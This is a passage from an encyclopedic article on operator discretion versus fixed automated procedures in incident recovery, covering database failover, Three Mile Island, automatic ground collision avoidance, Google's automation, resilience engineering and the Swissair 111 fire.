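# Operator discretion and fixed automated procedures in incident recovery

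## Recovery by hand and recovery by program

Incident recovery means returning a failed or degraded system to a safe or normal state. The incident might be a crashed database, a leak in a nuclear plant's cooling system, or a software release that stops customers from paying. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists recovery after detection and response in its computer security guidance.

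Recovery usually follows steps worked out in advance. A runbook is a set of written steps that a person carries out. Nuclear control rooms have their own version, the emergency operating procedure, which the crew follows after a serious disturbance. A fixed automated procedure is a recovery sequence that a program starts and completes by preset rules. The operator is the person responsible for running the system and for carrying out or supervising its recovery. Unlike a fixed program, an operator with a runbook can skip a step, change the order, refuse to continue or improvise. People who design and run such systems disagree about how much that freedom is worth.

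A recovery program often automates steps that were first written in a runbook for people to follow. The advice from AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, is typical. *OPS07-BP03 Use runbooks to perform procedures* (2023) recommends writing the steps as a checklist, with guidance on errors, exceptions and whom to call, then automating the short, frequently used runbooks first and most of the others over time. AWS's *Systems Manager Automation Runbook Reference* also uses "runbook" for scripts that software runs, which can be confusing. The older sense, a procedure that people follow, is more useful where the argument depends on who carries out the steps. AWS's *Operate* recommends runbooks for well-understood events and a separate document, the playbook, for investigating the rest, so a runbook works only if somebody has recognised the event correctly.

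Two common kinds of recovery in computing are failover and rollback. Failover moves work from a failed component or site to a standby. NIST's glossary entry *failover* describes the switch as typically happening without human intervention or warning, though people also do it by hand. Rollback returns a system to an earlier known state, for instance by replacing a faulty release with the previous one. Choosing the wrong one can be useless. If somebody accidentally deletes half the customer records, the standby copies the deletion within seconds, so failover doesn't help, but restoring last night's backup does.

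### One failover, done twice

Take an invented online bookshop. It keeps its orders in a database on one server, the primary, which continuously sends its changes to a second server, the standby. Every ten seconds a monitoring machine sends the primary a short message, a heartbeat, and expects an answer. At three in the morning the answers stop. The monitor pages the engineer on duty, who opens this runbook:

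1. Confirm that the primary has missed three heartbeats in a row.
2. Confirm that the standby is running.
3. Shut down the primary.
4. Promote the standby, so that it becomes the new primary and accepts orders.
5. Connect the website to the new primary and place a test order.
6. Wipe the old primary and rebuild it as the new standby.

PostgreSQL's *Failover*, a page in the manual of a widely used open-source database, explains why the old primary has to be out of action. If it restarts without any signal that another server has replaced it, both machines act as primary and the shop loses data. Until the last step provides a new standby, the shop is running on one server, with no other server ready to take over if it fails.

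A program can carry out all six steps. PostgreSQL has no built-in failure detection, but separate tools such as pg_auto_failover and CloudNativePG provide it. In an ordinary failure, when the primary really is dead, the program and the engineer reach the same result, but the program is faster. In other cases, their results can differ.

At step 1 the engineer can question the alarm. If orders still go through when the engineer opens the shop on a phone, the monitor has probably lost its own connection. The program can use only the missed heartbeats. For example, pg_auto_failover's listed settings are a check every five seconds, a five-second timeout, and two retries two seconds apart. A designer can add a witness, a third server that monitors from another position. According to PostgreSQL's manual, this prevents some needless failovers but adds complexity. A witness also helps only with the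 kinds of false alarm that its designer anticipated.

At step 2 the engineer can wait. Tonight the standby is running but is four minutes behind, and the data centre staff say on the phone that power will be back in two minutes. Two more minutes offline would do less harm than losing four minutes of orders. A program can also wait, for a time someone set in advance. CloudNativePG's *Automated failover* describes a delay setting, zero seconds by default, and notes that failing over is sometimes more disruptive than waiting for the primary to return.

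CloudNativePG also offers a wait that depends on a calculation. Suppose the shop has two standbys and requires one of them to confirm each order before the customer sees it accepted. The program promotes a standby only if R + W > N, where R is the number of standbys it can reach and promote, W is the number that must confirm each order, and N is the number that may hold confirmed orders. With both standbys in reach, 2 + 1 is greater than 2, so at least one of them is sure to hold all the confirmed orders. With only one in reach, 1 + 1 equals 2, and the latest orders may be only on the other standby, so the program promotes nothing and waits. Waiting is sensible here, but it is still part of a fixed procedure, and the formula cannot take into account outside information such as a phone call about a power cut.

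In step 3, the primary ignores the command to shut down. In this situation, CloudNativePG first tries a fast shutdown and, after a time limit, kills the database processes immediately, which can lose data. An engineer can call a colleague who knows the database better and ask whether a forced shutdown is safe, but people don't reliably do this. *On adaptive capacity in incident response* (Allspaw, Long and Cook, 2021) describes a company whose engineers delayed calling its expert support group or never called it, some because they were absorbed in the problem and others because they were overconfident. A member of the group then wrote a program that paged an expert once an incident passed a set duration or severity. Software can therefore call for help, but the engineers still have to work out what to do with the answer.

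Unlike the program, an engineer can change the order of the steps around step 4. Before promoting the standby, the engineer can do part of step 5 early and disconnect the website from the old primary, so that no order can reach it if it comes back online. But a hurried engineer can also promote the standby before dealing with the old primary, which is the accident that step 3 exists to prevent.

At step 5 the test order goes through, but the engineer notices that the book is selling at last year's price. Something is wrong with the standby's data, so the engineer keeps the shop shut while investigating. A program that tests only whether an order goes through would record a pass and open the shop.

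By step 6 the engineer has realised that some orders reached the old primary and never reached the standby. Wiping the old server would destroy the only record of them. Nothing in the runbook covers this. The engineer copies the disk, leaves the rebuilding until the morning and gives customer service a list of orders to enter by hand. The program wipes the disk. (GitHub, the code-hosting company, had a far larger version of this problem after an automatic failover in 2018.)

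A programmer could make the next version check the website from outside, compare prices, and copy the disk before wiping it. But a fixed procedure cannot include a response to a case that nobody foresaw. An engineer can work one out during the incident, using the evidence on the screen. The example also makes the engineer look better than real operators, because the engineer guesses right every time despite being tired and alone. Researchers can measure how often real operators guess right.

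### Deviations, mistakes and overrides

The engineer deviated at each step. A deviation is an intentional action, or refusal to act, that the procedure's current step does not direct. The definition builds on *Operators' Autonomous Decisions During Emergencies* (Massaiu, 2016), which reviewed experiments with nuclear control-room crews in a simulator in Halden, Norway. One of those studies counted every intentional action that the current step did not direct, such as additional, anticipated and new actions. For recovery, the definition adds two kinds of deviation in which the operator leaves something undone.

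| Kind | What the operator does | In the bookshop |
|---|---|---|
| Added | Supplements a step with an extra action | Looks at the website before accepting that the primary is down |
| Anticipated | Takes a later step early | Disconnects the website before promoting the standby |
| New | Does something that appears nowhere in the procedure | Copies the old primary's disk |
| Omitted | Leaves out a step and carries on | Skips the test order because real orders are already arriving |
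| Refused | Declines a step and holds the procedure there | Keeps the shop shut while the prices are wrong |

The distinction between added and new actions is not sharp, and waiting is best understood as refusing for a limited time. Omissions and refusals are easy to lose from the record because a log contains the commands that people gave. If an operator rightly declined a harmful step, the log may not include it.

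A deviation is intentional, unlike a mistake. An engineer who means to shut down the primary but types the name of the standby has made a mistake. So has one who forgets the test order, but one who skips it on purpose has deviated, even if the two logs are identical. Massaiu excludes accidental departures for the same reason. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), similarly distinguishes errors, which are unintended, from violations, which are deliberate and usually well-meant departures from a rule. However, it uses "mistake" for an intended action that is wrong. An engineer who deliberately promotes the standby early, wrongly certain that the old primary is dead, has made a mistake in HSE's sense. By the definition above, this is a deviation that turned out badly, since a deviation can be right or wrong.

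An override lets a person stop, block or replace an automatic action. In CloudNativePG, for example, a user can force a promotion that is blocked by the program's calculation, using a command documented as a last resort for people who understand what data they may lose. This is not a deviation by the program, because a person has acted on it from outside. An override is a weaker protection than discretion inside the procedure, since it helps only if somebody is watching, sees the trouble in time and has a suitable control.

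### Between the runbook and the program

Most recovery falls between a person following a checklist and a program running on its own. Google's account of its own automation describes five stages in automating database failover. At first, an engineer moves the database by hand. Engineers then use a script kept in one engineer's home directory, then a general script that everyone uses, then a script that ships with the database. In the last stage, the database detects the problem and fails over without human involvement. These stages differ mainly in who maintains the automation. A coarser division is enough for discussing the freedom to deviate from a procedure.

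An operator who starts a script decides whether to run it, when, and what to do first, but the script determines the steps that follow. Automation that waits for approval leaves the operator fewer decisions. AWS provides a step that pauses an automation until designated people approve or reject it, with a default time limit of seven days. Whoever writes the automation can insert this pause at any point. The approvers can refuse or delay, but to add a check or change the order of steps, they have to leave the automation and work by hand.

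When automation acts on its own, the operator can only override it, and often has little time to do so. The engineers who ran Google's advertising database needed 30 to 90 minutes to complete each failover by hand. In 2009 they finished Decider, a program that completed 95% of failovers in under 30 seconds. An operator cannot question an alarm, call the data centre and consult a colleague in that time, so an organisation that automates recovery this fully gains speed but gives up the operator's discretion.

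Automatic recovery need not follow fixed steps, though. An AI operations agent is a system built on a language model that investigates incidents and can choose and carry out repairs. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes such agents at Google and grades them on a scale from manual work to full autonomy. An agent at the top of that scale acts without a person and without a sequence written in advance. Unlike a fixed program, it has the capacity to deviate, which is the ability of whoever or whatever runs the recovery to depart from the steps when they do not fit the case.

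### Permission and ability

Operator discretion requires both the authority to deviate from procedures and the practical ability to do so, and a person can have one without the other. Massaiu describes a crew in a simulated emergency that was lowering the pressure in the reactor's cooling system when a set of heaters came on automatically and counteracted the pressure reduction. The crew understood the problem and had the switch to turn the heaters off, which it wanted to do, but it was anxious not to take any action that the procedures did not explicitly direct. For contingency actions like this one, it often leafed back and forth through the procedures looking for a justification. Crews from other plants took the same action without hesitation.

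Operators can also have the authority to act but lack the means. People planning for a failure of the automation tend to assume that staff can go back to doing the work by hand. Google warns that this assumption becomes false over time, because the functions that allowed the manual actions no longer exist. An engineer may then have the authority to move the database but no command for doing it. Engineers can also lose the skill through lack of practice. An AI operations agent that must wait for approval resembles the hesitant crew, since it can work out a repair but is not allowed to make it.

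### Four positions and three questions

There are four competing views on who should have this freedom and how much of it. Supporters of fixed procedures argue that the steps experts worked out beforehand are the safest way to do the job, so people should follow them and programs should run them wherever possible. Supporters of operator discretion argue that no procedure can specify every circumstance it will meet, so safety depends on people skilled at judging when and how to adapt it. Dekker (2003), in *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail*, contrasted these two views as models of what a procedure is. In a third view, the procedure is the default, but operators may depart from it under conditions that the rules define. In the newest view, modern systems have become too complex for fixed automation and too fast for people, so AI agents should choose the repairs within strict technical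 limits.

Much of the disagreement depends on three questions of fact. The first is how well operators improvise when the procedure does not cover the situation, because discretion is worth little if most improvised repairs make things worse. The second is what automated recovery does in a case its designers did not foresee. A program that halts and alerts an operator is much less dangerous than one that continues. The third is whether operators can still take over after a program has done the routine work for years. If they cannot, neither the override nor the right to depart from the procedure is of practical use.

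## The case for fixed procedures

Operators repairing a failed system are often tired and short of time, and their instruments may disagree. The people who write fixed procedures have days to think and can consult specialists. Supporters of these procedures conclude that people should make the hard decisions before an incident, and that an operator or a program should only carry them out during it.

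Training operators to decide well under pressure helps less than one might hope. In *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, the psychologist James Reason describes an accident that has killed people several times. Two people are inspecting an oil pipeline when one of them jumps into the inspection pit and collapses from hydrogen sulphide fumes. The other knows from training to stay out and radio for help, but jumps in too.

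Engineers can also test a fixed sequence beforehand, on a spare system or in a simulator, whereas an improvised repair is first tried during the incident. A test is only useful if the sequence later runs the same way, which is easier to guarantee with a program than with a tired engineer.

### Three Mile Island

The founding case is the accident of 28 March 1979 at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor heated water under enough pressure to keep it from boiling. A tank called the pressurizer controlled the pressure, and a relief valve on top could let steam out.

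At about four in the morning, the pumps that supplied the plant's steam generators stopped. The turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically. Pressure in the cooling system rose, and the relief valve opened. It should have closed when the pressure dropped, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped for more than two hours. A light in the control room showed only that the signal to close the valve had been sent. The operators took it to mean the valve was shut.

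Emergency pumps then started automatically and sent 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the cooling system. The operators cut the flow to less than 100 because the water level in the pressurizer was high and they had learned never to let that tank fill completely. The plant had no instrument that measured the water over the reactor core. According to the *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the staff assumed that enough water in the pressurizer meant enough water over the core, but the core was uncovered for long periods and overheated.

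The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) concluded that the core would have escaped damage if the operators had left the emergency pumps alone, even with a valve stuck open. Instead, the metal casing failed on about 90% of the fuel rods. The Commission estimated that the accident would cost between $1 billion and $1.86 billion if the plant could be repaired, but the damaged reactor never ran again.

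This example strongly supports the case for fixed procedures, because the automatic response was correct and people overrode it. One of the NRC's safety directors told the Commission that the nuclear industry had thought of the operator as "a force for good". Engineers who left the operator out of a safety calculation believed they were being cautious, because they assumed that an operator could only improve matters.

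However, the operators may have been doing what they had learned to do. The Commission found that the relevant procedures were confusing and that a crew could read them as calling for the wrong actions. Eighteen months earlier, a relief valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, a similar plant in Ohio, and the crew there had also turned off the emergency pumps. In Atomic Insights' *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, one of the Davis-Besse operators explains that "we were told to do it that way." If so, the crew at Three Mile Island cut the flow by following a preset rule about the pressurizer, which conflicted with the rule that engineers had built into the pumps. The accident is therefore better evidence against letting people override a working safety system than against letting them depart from written steps.

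It is also evidence that many surprises are foreseeable. Davis-Besse was running at only 9% of full power, its crew closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes, and the incident did no serious harm. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied both reactors, then warned colleagues in writing that the same mistake could cause a very serious accident, and asked for clear instructions to operators. No instructions had gone out when Three Mile Island failed 13 months later. A federal study in 1974 had already rated small leaks as much more likely than the large pipe breaks that worried designers. The President's Commission pointed out that, by the study's estimates, the country should have expected an accident like this within the 400 reactor-years it had accumulated. Engineers already had a solution but had failed to put it in the procedure, so nobody needed to improvise one.

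The Commission also called the people who run nuclear plants "an important safety system" and asked for operators who thoroughly understand how the plant works, which is closer to what supporters of operator discretion want.

### Procedures that need no diagnosis

The crew at Three Mile Island had a procedure for a loss of coolant, but to use it they first had to realise they were losing coolant. After the accident, the nuclear industry introduced symptom-based emergency procedures, which do not require operators to diagnose the fault first. Operators compare plant readings with limits in the procedure and take the action listed, whatever the cause.

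Suppose one step requires the crew to keep the emergency pumps at full flow unless pressure and temperature together show that the water is safely below its boiling point. The control room at Three Mile Island displayed both readings, but no instrument directly showed that the water was turning to steam. With this step and a table of boiling points, the crew would have left the pumps running even without knowing about the valve.

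Most of the world's pressurised-water reactors use procedures from a single industry body, the Westinghouse Owners Group. Massaiu quotes the group's unusual definition of "diagnosis" as the process of directing the operator to the right guidance for the plant's current state, which does not include identifying the cause. The procedures place the necessary checks in the main steps, foldout pages, and status trees. A status tree is a branching series of checks on a critical safety function, such as cooling the core. The crew works through the trees during the emergency, and if a function is in danger, the tree directs them to the procedure for restoring it. The procedures also rank the responses so the crew deals with the most serious threat first.

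Organising procedures by symptom rather than by cause greatly reduces what their writers have to foresee. Coolant can escape through hundreds of pipes, valves and seals, and a procedure organised by cause needs an entry for every leak. But in most cases the immediate need is the same, to keep the core covered with water, so a procedure organised by symptom may need only a few entries.

Massaiu distinguishes two arguments for following such procedures strictly. The first is that procedures should give detailed guidance for every contingency, so if a crew ever has to act on its own, the procedure needs rewriting to cover that situation. The second is that procedures cannot cover everything in detail, but following them will still prevent core damage, perhaps after some delay, so a crew that departs from them needs retraining. Supporters of the second argument accept a slower recovery because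 they fear errors of commission, in which an operator makes things worse by taking an action that wasn't required.

The second argument is stronger because it does not depend on perfect foresight. But it still requires, as Massaiu notes, that procedure writers can predict how accidents will develop well enough to plan the responses. It also requires the readings to be right. Studies of significant events at nuclear plants found that most involved something out of the ordinary, such as faulty instruments, more equipment failures than the safety analysis had allowed for, or conditions missing from the procedures. Researchers at Halden have run several simulator experiments on how crews cope in those cases.

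### When there is no time to think

Written steps are useless to an operator who has two seconds to act. Even the President's Commission, which wanted more attention paid to operators, accepted that equipment has to respond automatically to a large pipe break because the reaction must be so fast.

Fighter aircraft are an even clearer example. Pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they pass out, lose their sense of which way is up, or fixate on a target. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force has used since 2014, takes control of the aircraft to prevent them.

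Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes how the system combines precise navigation data, the aircraft's performance and a digital terrain map to determine whether a collision is imminent. If so, the system rolls the aircraft until the wings are level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. It acts at the last instant to avoid interrupting a pilot who is flying low on purpose. The pilot can override the manoeuvre but does not have to do anything to start it.

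A rough calculation shows how short that instant is. Ignoring any change in speed, an aircraft that starts a pull-up of this strength from a dive at angle γ loses a height of

h = (v²/g) × ln[(5 − cos γ)/4],

where v is its speed and g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 250 metres per second and an angle of 60 degrees, h is about 750 metres, not counting the time needed to level the wings. Every second of delay costs another 217 metres. A conscious pilot who takes three seconds to understand the problem has used up 650 metres before starting to pull. An unconscious one cannot start at all.

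A student pilot with the Arizona Air National Guard passed out during a high-speed turn in training. The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system rolled the plane upright and began to pull up, and the student woke in time to pull harder. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. Lockheed Martin counts 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. In December 2026, the head of the company's Israeli division said the system had saved at least that many. She also announced that Israel would install it on its own F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Aviation Week reported in September 2026 that the US Navy will also begin fitting the system to its Super Hornets and Growlers.

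These numbers are small, but each save is strong evidence, because it is hard to see how an unconscious pilot heading for the ground would have survived otherwise. However, the count leaves out any needless pull-ups by the system.

The system also shows that a fixed procedure can be tested repeatedly. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the Air Force and NASA flew about 1,600 automatic recoveries in 141 hours of flight tests on an F-16, some over the peaks and canyons of the Sierra Nevada. A pilot could not practise an improvised escape that often, and the attempts would vary.

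But ground collision is unusually well suited to a fixed automated procedure. The computer can measure the danger directly, one manoeuvre works almost every time, and doing nothing is fatal. A needless pull-up usually delays the pilot by a few seconds. Failover in the bookshop has none of these advantages, since the alarm may be false, waiting may be better, and a needless failover can lose orders. The success of Auto GCAS is therefore a much stronger reason to automate recoveries that resemble it than to automate others.

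### Google's argument for automation

The best-known case for automatic recovery in computing comes from Google's book on site reliability engineering, the company's term for using software engineers to run its services. The case rests mainly on consistency, speed and scale.

The book treats consistency as the primary value of automation for well-defined, known procedures. People who carry out the same procedure hundreds of times will not do it the same way each time, however careful they are, and the differences lead to oversights, damaged data and outages. Automation also makes improvements last. A programmer can correct a wrong step once in the code, whereas every engineer on the rota has to learn about a correction to a runbook and remember it.

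A program that repairs common faults shortens outages because it can redirect traffic or fail over before a person has finished reading the alert. Engineers can then spend the time saved on other work.

Scale matters most to a company of Google's size. If a server fails once every three years on average and takes an engineer an hour to recover, a business with 30 servers has ten failures a year, which one person can handle between other jobs. With 100,000 servers, it would have about 91 failures a day, enough to keep nearly four people busy around the clock. If every tenfold increase in servers requires ten times as many people, the service eventually becomes unaffordable. According to the book, many of Google's services passed the limit of manual operation long ago and could not keep running for long without automation.

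The arguments from speed and scale hold even if engineers never make a mistake, but they are about the average incident. A program that handles 90 of the day's 91 failures perfectly is worth having, but the remaining failure may be the one that puts the company in the news. The book's claim about consistency also applies only to known procedures, and the dispute about discretion is mostly about situations that no known procedure covers.

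### Reports from data centres

Supporters of fixed procedures can also cite failures that happen when staff do not follow them. In November 2025, a mistake in a maintenance procedure knocked out the cooling at a data centre used by CME, a large financial exchange, and disrupted trading for 11 hours. Researchers at the Uptime Institute, which advises and certifies data centres, include the case in their list of major outages.

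*Annual outage analysis 2026*, by Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk (2026), reports a survey of 199 respondents from February and March 2026. Respondents chose up to three answers for the most common ways in which human error had contributed to IT outages at their data centres over the past three years. Failure to follow procedures came first, with 59%, followed by incorrect processes or procedures, with 36%. The share for failure to follow procedures had already risen by ten percentage points between 2024 and 2025, according to FMLink's *Uptime's 7th annual data center outage analysis shows improvement but new risks*.

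The 59% is the share of respondents who named this as a common problem in outages involving human error, not a share of outages. The survey also does not distinguish deviations from mistakes. A rule against discretion would prevent only the deviations, while a program would prevent both.

The 36% figure is a reason not to rely on compliance alone. When a procedure is wrong, following it more strictly makes an outage more likely, and a program would carry out the wrong steps faster. Uptime's researchers recommend clearer processes and better system design as well as training and discipline.

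### The selection problem

A more basic objection to this kind of evidence is that it comes from accidents and outages, and nobody investigates the procedures people ignored when everything went well. Dekker discusses a 1987 study for an aircraft manufacturer in which Lautman and Gallimore identified pilots' deviation from basic procedure as a primary factor in almost 100 accidents. He replies that deviations may be just as common before safe outcomes. If so, finding them before accidents doesn't show that they caused the accidents.

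A hypothetical company has carried out 1,000 recoveries, of which 50 failed. Investigators find a deviation from procedure in 30 of the 50 failures, or 60%, and the managers demand stricter compliance. Whether they are right depends on how often operators also deviated in the 950 successes, which nobody has examined.

| Successes that included a deviation | Failure rate with a deviation | Failure rate without one |
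|---|---|---|
| 570 of 950 | 30 of 600 (5%) | 20 of 400 (5%) |
| 190 of 950 | 30 of 220 (14%) | 20 of 780 (3%) |

Deviations make no difference in the first row, but in the second, recoveries with a deviation fail about five times as often as those without one. The investigators' figure is 60% in both rows, so it can't be used to tell whether deviations raise the failure rate. Uptime's survey has the same problem because it covers outages but not the days without one.

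Some evidence suggests that ordinary work departs a great deal from the written steps. Reason reports a survey by Embrey of 4,000 people at a large petrochemical plant in England. Only 58% said they had the procedures open in front of them while doing a job, and 30% said they used procedures when solving problems. More than half of the operators, and more than half of the managers, used unofficial notes that workers had written for themselves. Some workers who did not have the procedures open may still have followed them from memory.

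Even a full count of successes would not show whether deviations cause failures. Operators are more likely to deviate when an incident is already going badly, so deviations could be more common before failures without causing them.

Defenders of fixed procedures can reply without counting cases, because in some accidents engineers can trace how the harm happened. An analysis of the Three Mile Island reactor found that full emergency cooling would have saved the core, and that finding would hold even if crews elsewhere had cut the flow a hundred times without harm. The crew at Davis-Besse made the same mistake without harm, but their reactor was at low power, so the outcome does little to show that cutting the flow is safe.

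Reason argues more generally that breaking a rule often does no harm in itself but can leave no room for the next error. British Rail prohibited shunters, who coupled wagons together, from standing between wagons while an engine was pushing them. Shunters sometimes did it anyway, usually without injury, but one who slipped could die between the buffers, and several did each year. People who habitually break rules also tend to overestimate their control over the result, according to Reason's research on drivers. His impression is that even the best trouble-shooters are right only about half the time.

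This explains well why a long run of harmless deviations proves little, but it does not answer Dekker's objection. If deviations make later errors more dangerous, they should still be more common before accidents than before safe outcomes, and the accident studies do not make that comparison. Dekker takes the claim that deviations are equally common before both from other authors and gives no count of his own. Reason's estimate about trouble-shooters is based on impression rather than measurement.

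The shunters are also a poor example to use in arguing for stricter compliance. Some wagons had couplings too short to connect unless the buffers were compressed, which happened only while the wagons were being pushed together. The shunters could not couple these wagons without breaking the rule. Reason, who favours a mixture of rules and judgement, attributes nearly 70% of human performance problems in the nuclear industry to bad procedures. A fairer test would compare results in the same emergency between crews that follow the procedure strictly and crews that do not.

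## The case for operator discretion

Supporters of operator discretion argue that incidents no procedure covers are a normal part of running a complex system, because equipment, software and workloads keep changing after procedures are written. In such an incident, an operator who may only follow the procedure has to carry out steps meant for a different problem.

Most of the theory supporting operator discretion comes from resilience engineering, the study of how people keep complex systems working when something unexpected happens. In *Dark knights*, Steen, Norman and colleagues (2024) date the field to the turn of the millennium and trace its ideas through the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen to W. Ross Ashby's work on cybernetics, the study of control. Researchers in the field study both why work usually goes well and why it sometimes fails.

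### Two models of a procedure

Dekker sets out the dispute as two models, which disagree at every premise.

| | Procedures as rules to follow | Procedures as resources for action |
|---|---|---|
| What a procedure is | The best thought-out, and so the safest, way to do the job | One aid among several, which cannot specify every circumstance or guarantee safety |
| What using it takes | Mostly simple if-then reasoning: if this happens, apply that checklist | Skilled thinking, because somebody has to decide whether and how the steps apply |
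| Where safety comes from | People following procedures | People judging well when to adapt a procedure, how, and when not to |
| How to make progress | Teach the procedures and make sure people follow them | Find out why practice differs from procedure, and help people adapt better |

In work-to-rule protests, staff obey every rule to the letter and the job doesn't get done, which suggests that procedures are not the best way to do it. Following a rule can also be fatal. According to Dekker, the firefighters who died when a wildfire caught their crew at Mann Gulch in 1949 were those who kept to the standing instruction to carry their tools everywhere.

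Dekker questions the claim about if-then reasoning, using the example of the checklist that airline pilots run before landing. Its items, such as lowering the landing gear and setting the flaps, are mechanical, and a computer could do them all. Yet when Dekker wrote, no airliner had a fully automated version. Approaches differ in timing, workload and priorities, so pilots choose when to do each item.

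Aircraft maintenance shows how managers can misread the gap between procedure and practice. Mechanics may have half an hour to prepare an aircraft that has several faults and is parked far from the right tools. They improvise, finish and sign the form. Their supervisors take the signature to mean that they followed the procedure, when the mechanics mean that they got the job done despite the shortages.

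The maintenance example supports discretion less than it seems to, because the airline could supply more time and tools. The landing checklist is a better example, because landing approaches will vary no matter how much the airline spends.

### Suchman's canoe and photocopier

The idea of a procedure as a resource for action comes from the anthropologist Lucy Suchman's *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987). Her best-known illustration is a canoeist about to run some rapids, who studies the water from above and plans a route, perhaps keeping left and then passing between two rocks. Once in the current, the canoeist reacts to the water with whatever skill is available, making movements that are not in the plan. The plan is still useful if it puts the canoeist in a good position to use that skill.

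Suchman also studied people using a photocopier with a built-in help system. Its designers had written a plan for each copying job, and the system inferred which step a user had reached from the few actions it could detect. Users sometimes misunderstood an instruction but still did something the system accepted. The system then displayed the next instruction, which they took as confirmation that everything was going well.

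A failover program whose only evidence is missed heartbeats has much the same problem as the photocopier. That problem was partly a lack of sensors, which designers can add, but they cannot decide in advance what every combination of readings will mean.

### The double bind

An operator who doubts the procedure can go wrong by following it or by departing from it. Dekker calls this a double bind, because others call operators inflexible if they follow steps that no longer fit and non-compliant if their own idea fails. At the time, operators often don't know how badly the procedure fits or whether the alternative will work.

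Managers who demand stricter compliance after an accident do not remove the bind, but they do change which error is more likely. Suppose an operator believes there is a probability p that the procedure doesn't fit. Following a procedure that doesn't fit costs F, and departing from one that does fit costs D. If we assume that a departure always works when the procedure doesn't fit, the operator should depart when

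p > D/(D + F).

If F is four times D, the threshold is 1/5, so a suspicion of just over 20% is enough. If the employer also punishes needless departures, and the operator dreads the punishment three times as much as D, the threshold rises to 4/(4 + 4), or 50%. The physical danger is the same, but the operator now waits for much stronger evidence, and collecting it takes time that an emergency may not allow. The simulator crew that searched its procedures for permission to turn off the heaters behaved much like this.

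Dekker argues that organisations giving operators more freedom must also train their judgement, because looser rules without better preparation would lead to more failed adaptations. For instance, an airline can teach pilots which tasks to drop first when they have too many. But Dekker concedes that nobody yet had a good general method for teaching people to adapt. This leaves a gap in the argument, which depends on operators adapting well.

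### Ashby's law

There is also a mathematical argument for discretion. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), Ashby, a British psychiatrist, stated the law of requisite variety, which limits how well any controller can keep a system steady. Let V_D be the number of different disturbances, V_R the number of responses the controller has, and V_O the number of different outcomes. Then

V_O ≥ V_D / V_R,

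provided that any single response leads to a different outcome for each disturbance. A perfect controller would produce one outcome, the normal state, whatever happened. For that, it needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances.

Suppose five things can go wrong at the online bookshop, each needing a different response. A dead server needs failover, a two-minute power cut needs waiting, a faulty release needs rollback, deleted records need restoring from last night's backup, and a full disk needs clearing. The recovery program can only fail over, wait or roll back. Since 5/3 is greater than 1, the faults must lead to at least two different outcomes. However well the program chooses among its three responses, the shop will return to normal after at most three of the faults and end up in some other state after the rest.

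Supporters of discretion add that no list of disturbances is complete. A person may be able to invent a response to a fault that isn't on the list, while a fixed program is limited to the responses it already has.

The law alone does not show that a person is needed, because it applies equally to people and programs, and a programmer could add the two missing responses. It also counts only disturbances that need different responses. Symptom-based procedures in nuclear plants avoid much of the problem because hundreds of possible leaks need the same immediate response. Having enough responses also does not mean that the operator will pick the right one. The argument for a person therefore depends on faults that nobody has listed, and on the person being able to devise something that works.

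### Software that nobody fully understands

David Woods, Richard Cook and John Allspaw, three researchers in resilience engineering, argue that such faults are routine in large software systems. A successful service becomes more complex as it grows, so surprises keep coming however good its past record. Engineers can't see the running software directly, so they build a mental picture of it from dashboards, logs and the commands they type. Their pictures differ, and each is wrong somewhere. During incidents and in the meetings afterwards, engineers often remark that they didn't know the system worked that way.

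The people who write runbooks and recovery programs also have an incomplete understanding of their systems. Woods, Cook and Allspaw therefore expect plans and automation to break down regularly, and they believe large systems almost always run with something broken while people compensate for it. They conclude that only people provide the adaptation that incidents require, and that without them every software system would eventually fail.

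In *When there’s no plan for this scenario, you’ve got to improvise*, Lorin describes leading the response to an incident where the only remedy was to restart a large number of services, which the company's deployment tool couldn't do in bulk. A group of engineers divided up the list, contacted each service's owners and tracked progress in a shared spreadsheet. Lorin generally opposes writing a script during an incident if the manual work is just as quick, because a hurried, untested script can do enormous damage. Lorin thinks improvising takes local expertise, the authority to do risky things, and coordination with other people. The expertise may be the hardest of these to keep because, as the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued, automating routine work deprives operators of practice.

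The fact that unattended software eventually fails doesn't settle who should handle a given database failover. Google's Decider handled nearly all such failovers without help. Woods, Cook and Allspaw make a better argument for operator discretion in the rest, where somebody has to notice that the usual explanation is wrong. They claimed in 2019 that only people can do this, but AI operations agents couldn't choose repairs then, so the claim needs new evidence.

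### Swissair 111

Dekker illustrates the failure to adapt with Swissair flight 111, which caught fire on its way from New York to Geneva on 2 September 1998 and crashed into the sea off Nova Scotia, killing all 229 people on board. He took the story from a newspaper article of January 1999, four years before the investigators finished. In that account, the co-pilot wanted to descend quickly and dump fuel early so the aircraft would be light enough to land. The captain told him not to descend too fast, insisted on going through the smoke checklists and put off the decision about fuel.

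The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Air transportation safety investigation report A98H0003* gives a more complicated sequence.

| Time after the first smell (min:s) | Event |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | The pilots notice an unusual smell in the cockpit |
| 2:36 | They see smoke |
| 3:37 | The captain makes an urgency call and asks to divert |
| 4:58 | The pilots choose Halifax and start descending |
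| about 7:00 | The captain tells the cabin chief that a checklist is about to start |
| 10:16 | The pilots agree to dump fuel before landing |
| 11:55 | The captain confirms being in the checklist for air conditioning smoke |
| 13:07 | The captain switches off cabin power, the first item on a different checklist, for smoke of unknown origin |
| 13:31 | The autopilot disconnects, and other systems begin to fail |
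| 14:04 | The pilots declare an emergency |
| 20:40 | The aircraft hits the water |

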